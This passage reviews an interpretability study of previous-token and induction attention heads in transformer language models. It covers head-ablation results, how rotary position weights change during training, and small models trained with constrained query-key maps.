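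| Model | Head | Rank as previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In Pythia-410m, the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 59 to 11 per cent. Li overstates this result in writing that the ablation eliminates induction. If the test used repeated random tokens, as Li's related measurements did, a model without induction would have a loss of more than 10, equivalent to a mean probability below 0.005 per cent.

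Which heads had the largest effect is still strong evidence. For at least 92 per cent of heads in each model, the intervention changed the loss by less than 0.01, and the largest change always came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. L14H26 also lost most of its attention to the previous token when Cheng's team switched off RoPE's fast planes in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Two different interventions therefore indicate that this head depends on its rotations.

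Llama's strongest previous-token head had less effect than L14H26. Redundancy between heads is a more likely reason than the head's position in layer 0. Li considers that layer too early to supply induction heads, but the previous-token head in the two-layer model discussed earlier is also in layer 0. Li uses redundancy to explain why other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect.

When Li removed the antisymmetric part of each head's map $M$ in GPT-2, the largest effect came from L5H1, an induction head, where the loss rose from 0.21 to 1.77. The effect for L4H11 was smaller, but this doesn't show that L4H11 depends on rotation less than the rotary heads do, because the operations on the two kinds of head differ. The antisymmetric part of $M$ in GPT-2 also handles content, while in a rotary head the phase is separate from the symmetry of $M$.

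### When the pattern appears in training

Li followed the same quantities through 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. At the start, every head had values typical of random weights. Between training steps 512 and 1,000, the score of each model's eventual previous-token head rose from 0.37 to 0.95. Over the same steps, the sine component's share of that head's rotary weights rose from about the 3rd or 4th percentile among the model's heads to the 90th or higher. Induction also appeared in this period.

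The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the weights or the behaviour changed first. Before the jump, the weights did not reveal which head would become the previous-token head.

The difference in $D$ between previous-token heads and others developed much later. Over roughly the next hundredfold increase in training data, the median head's $D$ fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in Pythia-410m and 0.453 in Pythia-160m, while the previous-token heads kept higher values. Their percentile is therefore high largely because $D$ fell in other heads. The sine component's share in the previous-token head rose only from 0.500 to 0.578. This fits the idea that the head's map stays partly random, but doesn't establish why.

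### Training with a rotation forbidden

To find out whether heads need a particular kind of map, Li trained models with two attention layers from scratch and penalised some solutions. In each sequence, every token had a usual successor that followed it 90 per cent of the time. Li drew new successors for every sequence, so a model had to learn them from the text with an induction circuit. The table shows how many training steps the circuit took to form, averaged over five runs. The last two figures come from the delays Li reports.

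| Position scheme | Constraint | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 |
| Learned absolute | Symmetric query–key map | 1,740 |
| Rotary | None | 940 |
| Rotary | Symmetric query–key map | about 1,560 |
| Rotary | No sine component | about 1,300 |

The constraints delayed learning, but every model eventually performed as well as the unconstrained ones and had strong previous-token and induction heads. These averages are imprecise because each condition had only five runs, but the slowdowns are unlikely to be due to chance ($p \le 0.008$ for each).

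A symmetric map can find the previous token with the causal mask's help. Fast waves with a negative weight can lower the current token's score, leaving equal peaks one token back and one token ahead, and the mask removes the one ahead. But this method needs large weights to separate the previous token clearly from its neighbours. With two waves of frequency 1 and 0.5, symmetric weights of −1 and 3.08 put the previous token only 0.083 above its immediate neighbours. A lead of 4.6 requires weights of about −56 and 172, while a one-step rotation of the same planes gives that lead with a weight of 7.9 on each. This may be why forcing symmetry nearly tripled the training time for absolute embeddings.

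The rotary models with symmetric maps had positional kernels indistinguishable from those of the unconstrained models. This is expected from the constant-vector design, whose map is already symmetric. The penalty still slowed training, perhaps because it also restricted how the heads could compare content. When Li suppressed the sine component instead, the kernel changed shape but still peaked one token back.

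The unconstrained models with absolute embeddings are the most relevant to whether such heads rotate positions. Li had not expected symmetry to be such a disadvantage for them, and found that they quickly learned to match embeddings antisymmetrically. This fits a one-step rotation of fast waves or a slope, and it contradicts the idea that absolute embeddings naturally lead to symmetric matching. Li suggests that large models reach a symmetric solution after about a thousand times more data. The low percentiles don't prove that this change happens, because a rotation of slow waves would also produce them.

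These models had only 128-dimensional token vectors, and their task required only induction. Larger models could learn other solutions. Li, the study's sole author, did not train any large model under the same constraints, but describes doing so as the direct way to disprove the account.
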